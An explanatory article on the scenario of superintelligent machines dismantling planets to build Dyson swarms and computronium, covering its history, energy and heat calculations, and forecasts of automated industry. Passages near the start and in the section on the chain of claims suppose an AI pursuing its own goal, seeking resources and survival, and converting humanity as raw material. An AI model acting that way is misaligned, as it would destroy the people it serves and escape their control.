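# Superintelligence and the conversion of the solar system into computers: the scenario and the debate about it

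## What the scenario says and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines one day to take planets apart and turn them into computers that run on the Sun's entire energy output. In the usual version, people build a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It designs self-replicating industry, in which machines mine raw material and build and power copies of themselves, so that capacity grows exponentially. The machines leave the Earth, dismantle a planet and use the material to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The swarm powers computers, which in the fullest version are made of computronium, matter arranged so that it computes as much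 as that amount of matter can.

Accounts differ on what the computers would be for. In some, they run enormous numbers of simulated people. In others, the superintelligence uses them to pursue a goal of its own, and humanity is among the raw materials it converts.

Most parts of the scenario are older than today's AI industry, and several of the people who came up with them were working on other problems, such as how to detect aliens or how to build a computer for simulating materials.

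### Dyson, Kardashev and the power of a star

Science fiction of the 1930s already described civilisations rebuilding their planetary systems to get more energy, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. The physicist Freeman Dyson set out the arithmetic in 1960, in a one-page report in *Science*. Astronomers had just begun to listen for alien radio signals, but Dyson thought an intelligent species might not want to send any. He proposed looking for waste heat, which such a species could not avoid giving off.

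In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson reasoned that any aliens we could observe would probably have existed for millions of years, and that their population and industry would have grown until matter or energy ran short. For a system like ours, he took the limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the total output of the Sun. He argued that using so much was "not absurd". At 1 per cent growth a year, an industry multiplies by a trillion in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about 10⁴⁴ ergs (10³⁷ joules), which the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight. The shell would have a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin and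 glow in the infrared at a wavelength of around ten microns. Dyson's main point was that astronomers could look for this glow with existing telescopes.

The builders in Dyson's report are living beings driven outward by population pressure, and they build a place to live. The report does not mention computers. Dyson also declined to make a forecast for humanity, writing "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", but he thought it might have happened in others.

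Many readers took Dyson to mean a solid ball. Decades later, the futurist Robert Bradbury complained about this in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), quoting Dyson's reply to letters in *Science* that he had in mind "a loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Bradbury adds that the original paper never asked for a sphere, though it does describe "a spherical shell". The correction matters because a star exerts no net pull on a uniform rigid shell around it, so one knock would set the shell drifting until it hit the star. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of astronomers, engineers and AI researchers at MIT, states that Dyson spheres must be swarms. It adds that even swarms need constant steering, because instabilities could otherwise ruin one within a few orbits.

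Four years after Dyson, the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated how strong an alien transmitter would have to be for us to hear it, and sorted civilisations by the power available to them, in what is now called the Kardashev scale. He set Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, Type II at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of a star, and Type III at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy. He gave the Dyson sphere as an example of Type II.

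People now commonly say that humanity has not yet reached Type I. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, went back to the 1964 paper and found the reverse: Kardashev had defined Type I as a level close to the one "presently attained on the earth". The idea that a Type I civilisation commands all the energy of its planet came from later writers. The astronomer Carl Sagan did much to start the change in 1973, when he proposed decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷, and humanity at "something like Type 0.7". Sagan's book contains no equation, but the one that others derived from his steps usually goes by his name:

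K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power that a civilisation uses, in watts. Each full step of K is a factor of ten billion.

| | Power in watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's original Type I (the Earth in 1964) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2015 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.72 |
| Humanity now, roughly | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sunlight striking the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

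Because the scale is logarithmic, 0.73 and 2.06 are much further apart than they look. The Sun puts out about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and an economy has to double 44 times to grow by that factor. At 1 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 70 years and all 44 take about 3,100, close to the 3,200 years that Kardashev calculated. An industry that copied itself once a year would need 44 years if nothing slowed it down. Almost all the disagreement about timing comes from that difference in doubling time. One thing that would slow growth is the energy needed to dismantle planets, which Dyson put at 800 years of sunlight for Jupiter. A calculation published in 2013 starts with Mercury, a far smaller planet. The scale has since spread from astronomy to business, and SpaceX invoked it when it applied for a licence for computing satellites.

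### Intelligence and matter, from Good to Bradbury

The idea of a machine that does the designing came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though many writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept that condition when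 he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Other writers have left it out, which makes Good's claim look unconditional.

By Good's definition, the machine can design better machines than its makers can. But each improvement could still be harder to make than the one before, and the process could then level off instead of exploding. Good also thought the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

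Computronium had a more modest origin in 1991, when Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, both at MIT, proposed it as "programmable matter", a substrate on which one could model almost any real object. Toffoli's curriculum vitae at Boston University (2021) lists the CAM-8, a computer that the two men developed between 1987 and 1993 to embody the concept. It was a cellular automaton machine: it simulated a grid of simple cells, each updating its state by a fixed rule from the states of its neighbours. Toffoli described the design as "indefinitely scalable", and one of its uses was simulation in materials science.

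By 1998 the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology and life extension, were using the word on their mailing list to mean matter optimised for computing in general. When one member asked where it came from, Leitl (1998) answered with a passage by Margolus, who expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be large crystalline arrays of identical, invertible elements. An invertible element can run backwards because it never erases information. This matters at such a large scale because erasing information unavoidably produces heat. Margolus's stated reason for making the elements identical was that they would be easier to design, build and test.

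The roboticist Hans Moravec described the whole solar system filled with such matter in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He imagined robots spreading into space and competing there. As open territory ran out, success would depend on making better use of the matter they already had, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe was a meaningful computation. He estimated that the information in a human brain fits in under 10¹⁵ bits, and a person together with a simulated body and surroundings in 10¹⁸, so a city of a million would take 10²⁴. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms, and at 100 atoms per bit those would hold 10³⁰ cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

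The figure of 100 atoms per bit is cautious compared with the theoretical limit Moravec cites, which would allow about a megabyte in the space and mass of one hydrogen atom. His atom count is less cautious because it includes the Sun, which holds more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass. If the Sun were left burning, only about a thousandth of those atoms would be available, still enough to store some 10²⁷ cities. This estimate doesn't cover how fast the cities could run or how they would get rid of their heat.

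Heat led Bradbury to his own design. Members of the Extropians list had been talking about "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet, and in 1997 he began to work out what the limit would be. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called the planet-sized version obsolete because an object as big as Jupiter cannot use all the power of a star without melting. A body with Jupiter's surface area would reach about 18,000 kelvin, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface, if it had to radiate the Sun's full output, so the computer has to be spread out.

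Bradbury's answer was the Matrioshka brain, several Dyson swarms nested one inside another like the Russian dolls it is named after. The innermost layer collects sunlight, computes with it and gives off waste heat. The next layer runs on that heat and gives off heat at a lower temperature, and so on outward until the last layer is not much warmer than interstellar space. Bradbury had studied microbiology, and he credited the idea partly to organisms that live off what other organisms produce. He traced the rest to Dyson, to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman on building things at very small scales, and to Eric Drexler's nanotechnology. On the first page of *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) warns that the manuscript has not been peer reviewed and that readers should rely on it only if they can convince themselves that it is accurate.

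Physicists and engineers have since questioned the cold outer layers. A cold computer uses less energy per operation but needs a large surface to radiate its heat. Curtis and colleagues report an argument by the astronomer Jason Wright, one of their co-authors, that compact, hotter swarms do more computing per unit of mass and that very cold ones are an inefficient design. Others still defend the cold designs. Curtis and colleagues also note that signals take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star. That may be too slow for the whole swarm to think as one mind, and it might work more like a loose federation instead.

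Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which posthuman minds break up the planets to make computronium, introduced the idea to readers who had never seen the mailing lists.

### A hope, a fear and a joke

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees this future as the purpose of intelligence. In the interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) was asked whether the expansion of human intelligence was an end in itself. He answered that we would ultimately "saturate all of the matter and energy in our area of the universe" with it, and that dumb matter would wake up. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, made this the last of six epochs in the history of the universe and called it "The Universe Wakes Up". In his account, the intelligence is ours, or at least descends from ours.

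Moravec described much the same process but was less sure that any humans would be around for it. In the 1992 essay, a human mind that moves into cyberspace is slow and expensive to run, and it has to earn its memory and computing time in a market against minds without simulated bodies. It can trade away its human parts one by one to keep up, but Moravec thought that nothing human would be left at the end. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions, he described in 1995 a sphere of cyberspace that expands toward the Earth and transforms matter as it goes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He still sounds fascinated by the prospect, and it is hard to classify him as either optimistic or alarmed.

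In a 2008 interview, recounted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson called his sphere "a little joke" and remarked that people become famous only for the things they don't think are serious. Nielsen takes the subject seriously, and writes that many of his readers will have felt stung when others dismissed such talk as science fiction. Dyson's idea has nonetheless led to research, and the search for waste heat from alien industry is now an established branch of astronomy. At the MIT meeting of June 2025, about 25 people discussed how artificial minds the size of a star or larger might behave and how a telescope could detect them. They concentrated on minds powered by giant black holes.

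### The chain of claims

People who say that superintelligence will turn the solar system into computers, and that we should act on that prospect, are making at least five claims: that the conversion is physically possible, that it could happen soon, that a machine would do it, that its moral stakes are vast, and that it should guide what we do now. Each claim needs its own support. Strong evidence from physics that the conversion is possible, for example, doesn't answer the ethical question of how much it matters.

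The best-supported claim is that the conversion is physically possible. Dyson's energy budget has held up, and no known physical law forbids a swarm. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) surveys the limits that physics sets on the density, speed, size, heat and communication of very large computers. These limits constrain the design but don't rule it out. However, a machine can be physically possible without anyone knowing how to build it, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself from raw rock.

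Whether the conversion could come soon depends on how quickly AI systems take over research and engineering, and how quickly machines can then copy themselves. Dyson and Kardashev both accepted the physics but thought in terms of thousands of years, so a reader can agree with them and see no reason to hurry.

Authors have given different motives for the conversion. Dyson's was population and Moravec's was competition. The usual argument today is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. On this view the machine's final goal hardly matters, because matter and energy help with nearly everything. People might also ask an obedient machine to convert the solar system, and guarding against that requires different precautions.

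The claim about moral stakes starts from the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom estimated how many lives it could support, and the number is so large that a small change in the chance of securing them seems to outweigh almost anything else. This argument needs premises that physics cannot establish, such as that a simulated person counts morally and that it is good to bring more people into existence. Those who accept them tend toward longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, or in its strong form the most important one. They worry above all about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

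People who grant all of that still disagree about what to do. Many longtermists want more caution with AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, wants technology and machine intelligence to grow as fast as possible, and its followers look forward to much the same cosmic future. Others object to letting the scenario guide any decisions, because AI systems already do damage through discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation, fraud and pollution (the "present harms"). Some critics also make the distraction claim, that attention to superintelligence reduces the attention, money or regulation given to present harms. Unlike most claims in this debate, it is about the present, and surveys, budgets and legislative records can provide evidence for or against it.

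## Taking Mercury apart: the 2013 calculation

In 1960 Dyson worked out how much energy it would take to dismantle Jupiter, but he gave no method or timetable. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg gave both for Mercury. They calculated that automated machines could take the planet apart in 31 years and 85 days and use half its material to build a Dyson swarm.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe that has had plenty of time to produce them. They wanted to show that a civilisation able to reach other stars could also reach other galaxies. That makes the puzzle worse, because aliens from millions of galaxies would have had time to get here. The swarm would power the launch of probes to those galaxies, though the same power could run computers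 instead. Of their main designs, the one that uses the most energy sends two 15-tonne probes to each of some 760 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The whole launch takes six hours of the swarm's output, which explains the paper's title.

### A method for machines that do not exist

Armstrong and Sandberg call their approach exploratory engineering, a term they take from Eric Drexler. It means working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be developed by future engineers. They admit that compatibility with physics is much easier to establish than plausibility. To decide what is plausible, they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature already does, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

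Their example from nature is the acorn, a solar-powered machine weighing about a gram that builds a huge factory for making more acorns. For automation, they cite a self-replicating lunar factory that NASA designed in 1980. If both assumptions hold, a project's size is no longer a barrier, because a small factory can build a larger one.

The calculation depends heavily on these assumptions. An acorn grows in soil, with air and water, so it doesn't prove that a machine could copy itself from dry rock in a vacuum. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the setting is harsher, but they answer that roots already extract minerals from many kinds of ground and that engineers could also use lasers and detailed chemistry. They expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence at some point "over the next few millennia". The 31 years are therefore how long the job would take once the machines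 exist, and there is a separate dispute about how soon AI could start it.

### From one square kilometre to a swarm

The plan places the swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is ample because most of a collector could be reflective film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held on a frame of stiffer struts. The film would concentrate sunlight on a heat engine or solar cells.

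Dyson needed all of Jupiter because his builders would live on the structure. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, estimated that a shell of habitats around the Sun, built about as heavily as the wall of a house, would have 60 times Earth's mass. Mercury has only about an eighteenth of Earth's mass, which is still plenty for collectors without habitats.

The construction works as a loop. Machines on Mercury mine rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn the rock into collectors, the collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the extra power lifts more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg use these inputs:

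| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting power supply | 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
| Sunlight that reaches the machines as usable power | One third |
| Share of that power that lifts material | One tenth |
| Energy to lift a kilogram to escape velocity | About 9 megajoules |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | One half |
| Time to turn material into collectors in the right orbit | 5 years |

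Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so in the first turn of the loop, one square kilometre of collectors yields 3 gigawatts after losses. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms of material off the planet each second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. The usable half makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

A full swarm needs a collecting area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. If that area grew 670-fold in every five-year cycle, the swarm would be complete in slightly fewer than six cycles, or about 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's model is more detailed, with material going up continuously and each load then taking five years to process. But the rough count comes close to their answer and shows how the growth produces it. It also shows why they think the details matter little as long as the loop works. If each cycle yielded only a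 tenth as much, the area would grow 67-fold per cycle and the swarm would take about 46 years.

As with any exponential process, nearly everything happens at the end. Most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years.

In the model, energy is the only scarce resource. But the miners, launchers, refineries and receiving antennas would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and the paper does not account for them separately. Sandberg has since said that his main difficulty is working out how many machines of each type to build at each stage.

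Mercury's geology is another difficulty. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, notes that most of Mercury's iron is in its core and that the crust is only about 1 per cent iron by weight. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for some of this, saying that the early stages would waste more material and that the first collectors might have to contain less iron. Smith, then a physics undergraduate at Edinburgh, preferred Mars, which is easier for spacecraft to reach and has a crust with 14 per cent iron. Smith's plan is also far smaller, with about 5.5 billion satellites that would match humanity's 2019 power consumption within fifty years of the start of construction. The Mercury plan assumes much faster growth, passing that level during its second five-year cycle in the rough count above.

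### Plenty of energy, too much heat

The energy needed to pull a uniform sphere apart against its own gravity is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For Mercury this comes to about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the figure Armstrong and Sandberg use. The Sun gives off that much in 78 minutes. Their assumed losses multiply the requirement by thirty, to about 39 hours of sunlight, which is still tiny next to the 800 years that Dyson calculated for Jupiter. Once a large swarm exists, then, there is no shortage of energy. It is much harder to deliver the power to the planet and to get rid of the heat.

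A critic in an online discussion argued that mirrors and lenses could not deliver the 10²⁴ watts that the disassembly reaches in Armstrong and Sandberg's graph. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target brighter than the source of the light. If they could, sunlight could heat an object until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy. Mercury could therefore receive at most what an equal area of the Sun's surface gives off. The principle is right, but the critic's estimate of this limit, about 10¹⁵ watts, is too low. The Sun's radius is about 285 times Mercury's, so the limit is the Sun's output divided by 285 squared, or 5 × 10²¹ watts. Mirrors would still fall short by a factor of 200.

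Sandberg replied that the plan does not depend on mirrors to deliver energy, because it assumes that the collectors convert sunlight into electricity, or into microwaves that antennas on Mercury receive. The 2013 text supports him, since its mirrors only focus light onto the engines, and the system then beams the energy to the planet. Conversion avoids the brightness limit because each collector releases its waste heat into space and sends on a beam that carries very little entropy. The critic insisted that the second law of thermodynamics rules out every such method, but a solar-powered laser can heat a small target far above the temperature of the Sun's surface without violating that law.

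The heat is a more serious problem. A planet in a vacuum can cool only by radiating, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature T at which a surface of area A radiates a power P:

T = (P / σA)^¼

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Suppose that a tenth of the 10²⁴ watts ends up as heat at Mercury's surface, which has an area of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. The surface would have to reach about 12,000 kelvin to radiate it away, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Assuming a tenth is lenient, because only a tenth of the delivered power goes into lifting, and the other nine tenths break chemical bonds, reprocess material or go to waste. Some of that could happen in orbit, but if those nine tenths all became heat on the ground, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin.

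In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman compared these temperatures with what machinery can withstand. Tantalum hafnium carbide, the material with the highest melting point, melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Most of Mercury's material melts at about 2,000 kelvin and boils at or below 3,000. Refrigeration doesn't help, because the refrigerator's hot side has to survive too.

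The planet couldn't absorb the heat either. Conduction through rock is far too slow to spread 10²³ watts through Mercury, and even if the machines could spread it evenly, the planet would warm by 1,500 kelvin in a month. Armstrong and Sandberg worried about how to cool the core as the work exposed it, and suggested that its heat might help to power the project, but they did not calculate the surface temperature.

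A slower schedule solves the problem, but because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, even a modest cut in temperature requires a very large cut in the rate of work. The table gives the time needed to supply Mercury's binding energy at several surface temperatures. The first column of times uses thequantummilkman's assumption that each joule of lifting produces one joule of heat. The second uses nine joules of heat, the worst case in Armstrong and Sandberg's split.

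| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time, 1 joule of heat per joule of lifting | Time, 9 joules of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10¹⁸ W | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 7 × 10¹⁹ W | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 3 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 1 × 10²¹ W | 53 years | 470 years |

These times are too short because the planet's radiating surface shrinks as the work goes on. Allowing for that makes each about two thirds longer.

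By thequantummilkman's reckoning, the schedule would hold for about two decades, until the surface reaches its limit and the work can't keep speeding up. The delay matters a great deal for whether Mercury could be dismantled within a human lifetime, but it hardly affects Armstrong and Sandberg's argument, because they are comparing the project with billions of years of cosmic history.

The job becomes much less difficult if the builders need less of the planet. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about 8 grams per square metre, one five-hundredth of the 3.92 kilograms in the plan. Without struts and engines, a whole swarm made of this film would weigh a thousandth as much as Mercury. If half the rock is waste, the machines would have to lift 0.2 per cent of the planet, which takes about 0.3 per cent of the binding energy. At 1,000 kelvin, this would take 45 years instead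 of 13,000, or 400 years in the worst case for waste heat.

Sandberg himself now prefers very light foil collectors held up by the pressure of sunlight, and says Mercury is safe because he would need only the biggest asteroids. Asteroids are also easier to keep cool, since they are small and far apart. If thequantummilkman's figure for the mass of the asteroid belt is right, the bare film would use about a seventh of the belt.

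The heat objection therefore defeats the 31-year timetable for dismantling all of Mercury, but it is a much weaker objection to building a swarm in decades, provided that somebody has the self-copying factories. The lighter design gives its builders the Sun's power, but it doesn't help anyone who wants all of Mercury's matter for computers, because they would still have to lift every tonne.

### What the swarm could compute

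Computers turn the energy they use into heat, and for one basic operation physics sets a minimum. Landauer's limit states that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts went into erasing bits at that temperature, the swarm could erase about 10⁴⁷ of them every second. Real computers use far more energy than the minimum, so this is a ceiling.

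Without the Sun's own matter, Moravec's simulated cities would take up about 10⁵¹ bits. At 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, the machine could erase each bit only about once every three hours. Energy would run short long before storage did, and most of the matter would be idle most of the time. Computers built from Margolus's invertible elements might do better, but correcting their errors would still create heat.

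The ceiling is higher for a colder swarm, which also has to be larger. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derived the best possible rate r for a swarm at temperature T around a star with luminosity L and surface temperature T*:

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

The middle term is the simple Landauer estimate. The last term is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, which is about 95 per cent for a swarm at 300 kelvin around the Sun. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a reservoir at the same temperature. The result is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, slightly above the simple estimate.

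The swarm would have to orbit at 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to stay at 300 kelvin while catching all the Sun's light and radiating only outwards. At Mercury's distance it would be at about 630 kelvin and could perform 7 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. The cooler swarm has twenty times the area but does little more than twice the computing. Wright found that, for large swarms in general, doubling the mass raises the rate by only about 20 per cent. Cooling the swarm from 300 kelvin to 3 would allow about a hundred times as many operations but would require a hundred million times the area.

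Wright concludes that builders short of material should place it as close to the star as their equipment can bear, because the stronger sunlight more than makes up for the efficiency lost by running hotter. Even builders with enough material for a complete swarm would have little reason to make it very cold. Lacki argues that civilisations capturing the light of a whole galaxy should build very cold structures. He imagines a screen of artificial dust barely warmer than the background radiation of space, which would give the highest possible efficiency. They disagree mainly because Wright assumes that mass is hard to collect, whereas Lacki looks for ways to cover an enormous area with very little of it.

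Wright's analysis also counts against the nested swarms of Bradbury's Matrioshka brain. If an inner shell computes at the limit and passes its heat to a colder outer shell that does the same, their combined rate equals that of the outer shell working alone. The inner shell only moves some of the computing to a higher temperature. With less than ideal engines, inner shells reduce the total.

This result holds only for computers that operate at Landauer's limit. If they are much less efficient, so that each operation uses a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature, nesting does help. The energy one shell uses comes out as heat, and the next shell can extract work from it. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 kelvin down to 10, could together do work at about 3.6 times the rate at which the star gives off energy. This is physically possible because the shells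 use the same energy several times, at lower and lower temperatures. So Bradbury's design suits inefficient computers better than perfect ones, although he meant it to describe the limit.

### How seriously Dyson meant it

Dyson called his sphere "a little joke" in 2008, but in other, more specific statements he separated the search for aliens from the construction plan. The 2008 remark alone might suggest that later engineers have been elaborating on something he never believed.

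Dyson was serious about the search. In *Maker of Patterns*, Morris interviewed him at 94, and Dyson called the argument that a large civilisation must give off detectable infrared radiation "correct and uncontroversial". He said he had unfortunately gone on to speculate about how to build a shell, by spinning Jupiter faster until material left its equator and formed a ring, then moving the material into place around the star, all within a few thousand years. He described these remarks as order-of-magnitude estimates that journalists and science-fiction writers had mistaken for descriptions of real objects. A year or so earlier, in Glass Bead's *The Way of the Pacific*, he had said that his interest was "not at all the structure itself and its engineering".

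Dyson was recalling, as an old man, work he did in his thirties and forties, when he was more interested in engineering than he later admitted. Wright quotes a 1966 essay in which Dyson returned to the subject and described ways to take planets apart. Dyson called the methods "crude and clumsy" and offered them as an existence proof. If a clumsy method would work, then taking a planet apart is possible, whatever better methods somebody finds later. Armstrong and Sandberg reason in much the same way. In the 1966 essay Dyson declined to discuss motives, reasoning that one in a million technological societies might feel driven to do anything physically possible, however crazy.

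Dyson's harshest comment was about a *Star Trek* episode featuring a solid Dyson sphere. Howell (2020) reports in *'Dyson sphere' legacy* that Dyson watched the episode and found it fun but "all nonsense". Dyson also thought the sphere had the wrong name. In *The Dyson sphere*, a recorded reminiscence, he said he got the idea from the novelist Olaf Stapledon, whose *Star Maker* had appeared in 1937.

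Dyson did want life to spread through space. He told Glass Bead that the universe was "sort of boring the way it is now", and said yes when asked whether humans had a responsibility to transform it. But he expected living things to do it, by branching into perhaps a million species. In the same interview, he argued that digital machines were the wrong tool for building intelligence because brains do not work in zeros and ones.

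## How soon after automated research: the 2026 dispute over Dyson swarms

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule starts only when self-copying machines exist, and in 2013 they thought that might take millennia. Some AI researchers now expect such machines soon after AI systems take over AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent new technologies much faster than people can. She thinks that a year or two into that process, the agents would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies", such as spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule).

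Cotra's sentence is about developing such technologies and does not mention Dyson swarms. Building one would take further time after somebody had worked out how. But people who make this kind of forecast often include Dyson swarms among these technologies.

Cotra explains how automated research might lead to automated industry in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She defines three thresholds by asking what would happen in a field if every human stopped working. At "adequacy", machines could keep the work going, even if badly. At "parity", losing the humans would do less damage than losing the machines. At "supremacy", output would rise because humans had been slowing the work. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects parity roughly two years after that, with supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data than today's to learn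 new skills, including how to run mines, chip factories and robots. In her view, automating the production of AI would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machinery for it to control, and the dispute is mostly about this step.

### The half that nobody had worked out

Denain and Ho quote Cotra's forecast and respond to it in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay published by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI. The essay gives only their own views. They divide the argument into two claims. The first is that once AI systems do all AI research, they will quickly become much better than human experts. Denain and Ho find this quite plausible, because the obstacles they have studied don't look strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these systems could build the science-fiction technologies within a couple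 of years. That would follow if a shortage of brilliant workers were the main limit on technology, but Denain and Ho don't know whether it is.

Denain and Ho complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become, but rarely about how difficult it is to build a Dyson sphere. They propose a method with three steps. The first is to pick a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. The second is to state assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can use. The third is to estimate how long those workers would take.

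Denain and Ho argue that nobody needs to model a mind much cleverer than any human, in response to the objection that nobody can. They consider instead a billion AI workers, each about as good as the best human experts. If these workers could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If not, the cleverer ones might still manage it, but the two sides would at least know which extra abilities they were arguing about.

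Denain and Ho respond to another objection, that this kind of engineering on paper never works, with two counterexamples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites was about 19 years early. They admit that they picked successes and that a full list of failures might look much worse. Both examples also show a long gap between a sound calculation and a working machine, which Cotra expects AI to close.

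Denain and Ho give no timetable of their own and don't claim that Cotra is wrong. They consider Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of the right kind of engineering, but it doesn't assume a particular AI workforce. The only person they could think of who had published a calculation with that assumption was Damon Binder, a physicist who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

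### Robots that build robots

Binder's work is part of a wider argument about what some researchers call the industrial explosion. Today an economy can build more factories but not more workers to run them. If robots could do the work, the economy could build more robots too, and put most of its output into growing.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and fully autonomous factories copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology provides very small machines that can build almost any structure physics allows. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that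 doubles every week.

The yearly figure has the most support, and much of it comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with a single product. If a is the share of output that goes on materials and repairs, and b is the value of the machines and buildings it takes to produce one unit of output a year, the fastest the economy can grow is

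r = (1 − a) / b

Suppose materials and repairs take up three tenths of output, and machinery costs as much as it produces in a year. Then r is 0.7, and the economy doubles in about a year. Binder did the equivalent calculation for 402 American industries, using official 2017 tables of what each industry buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

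Binder also estimated a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years including construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the estimate, because they account for such a small part of total output. He assumed no new technology. The present economy grows much more slowly mainly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

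The explosion would start slowly because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. On this estimate, the economy would not yet have doubled once by the end of Cotra's "year or two".

All this describes the fastest possible growth, and an economy could easily grow more slowly. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

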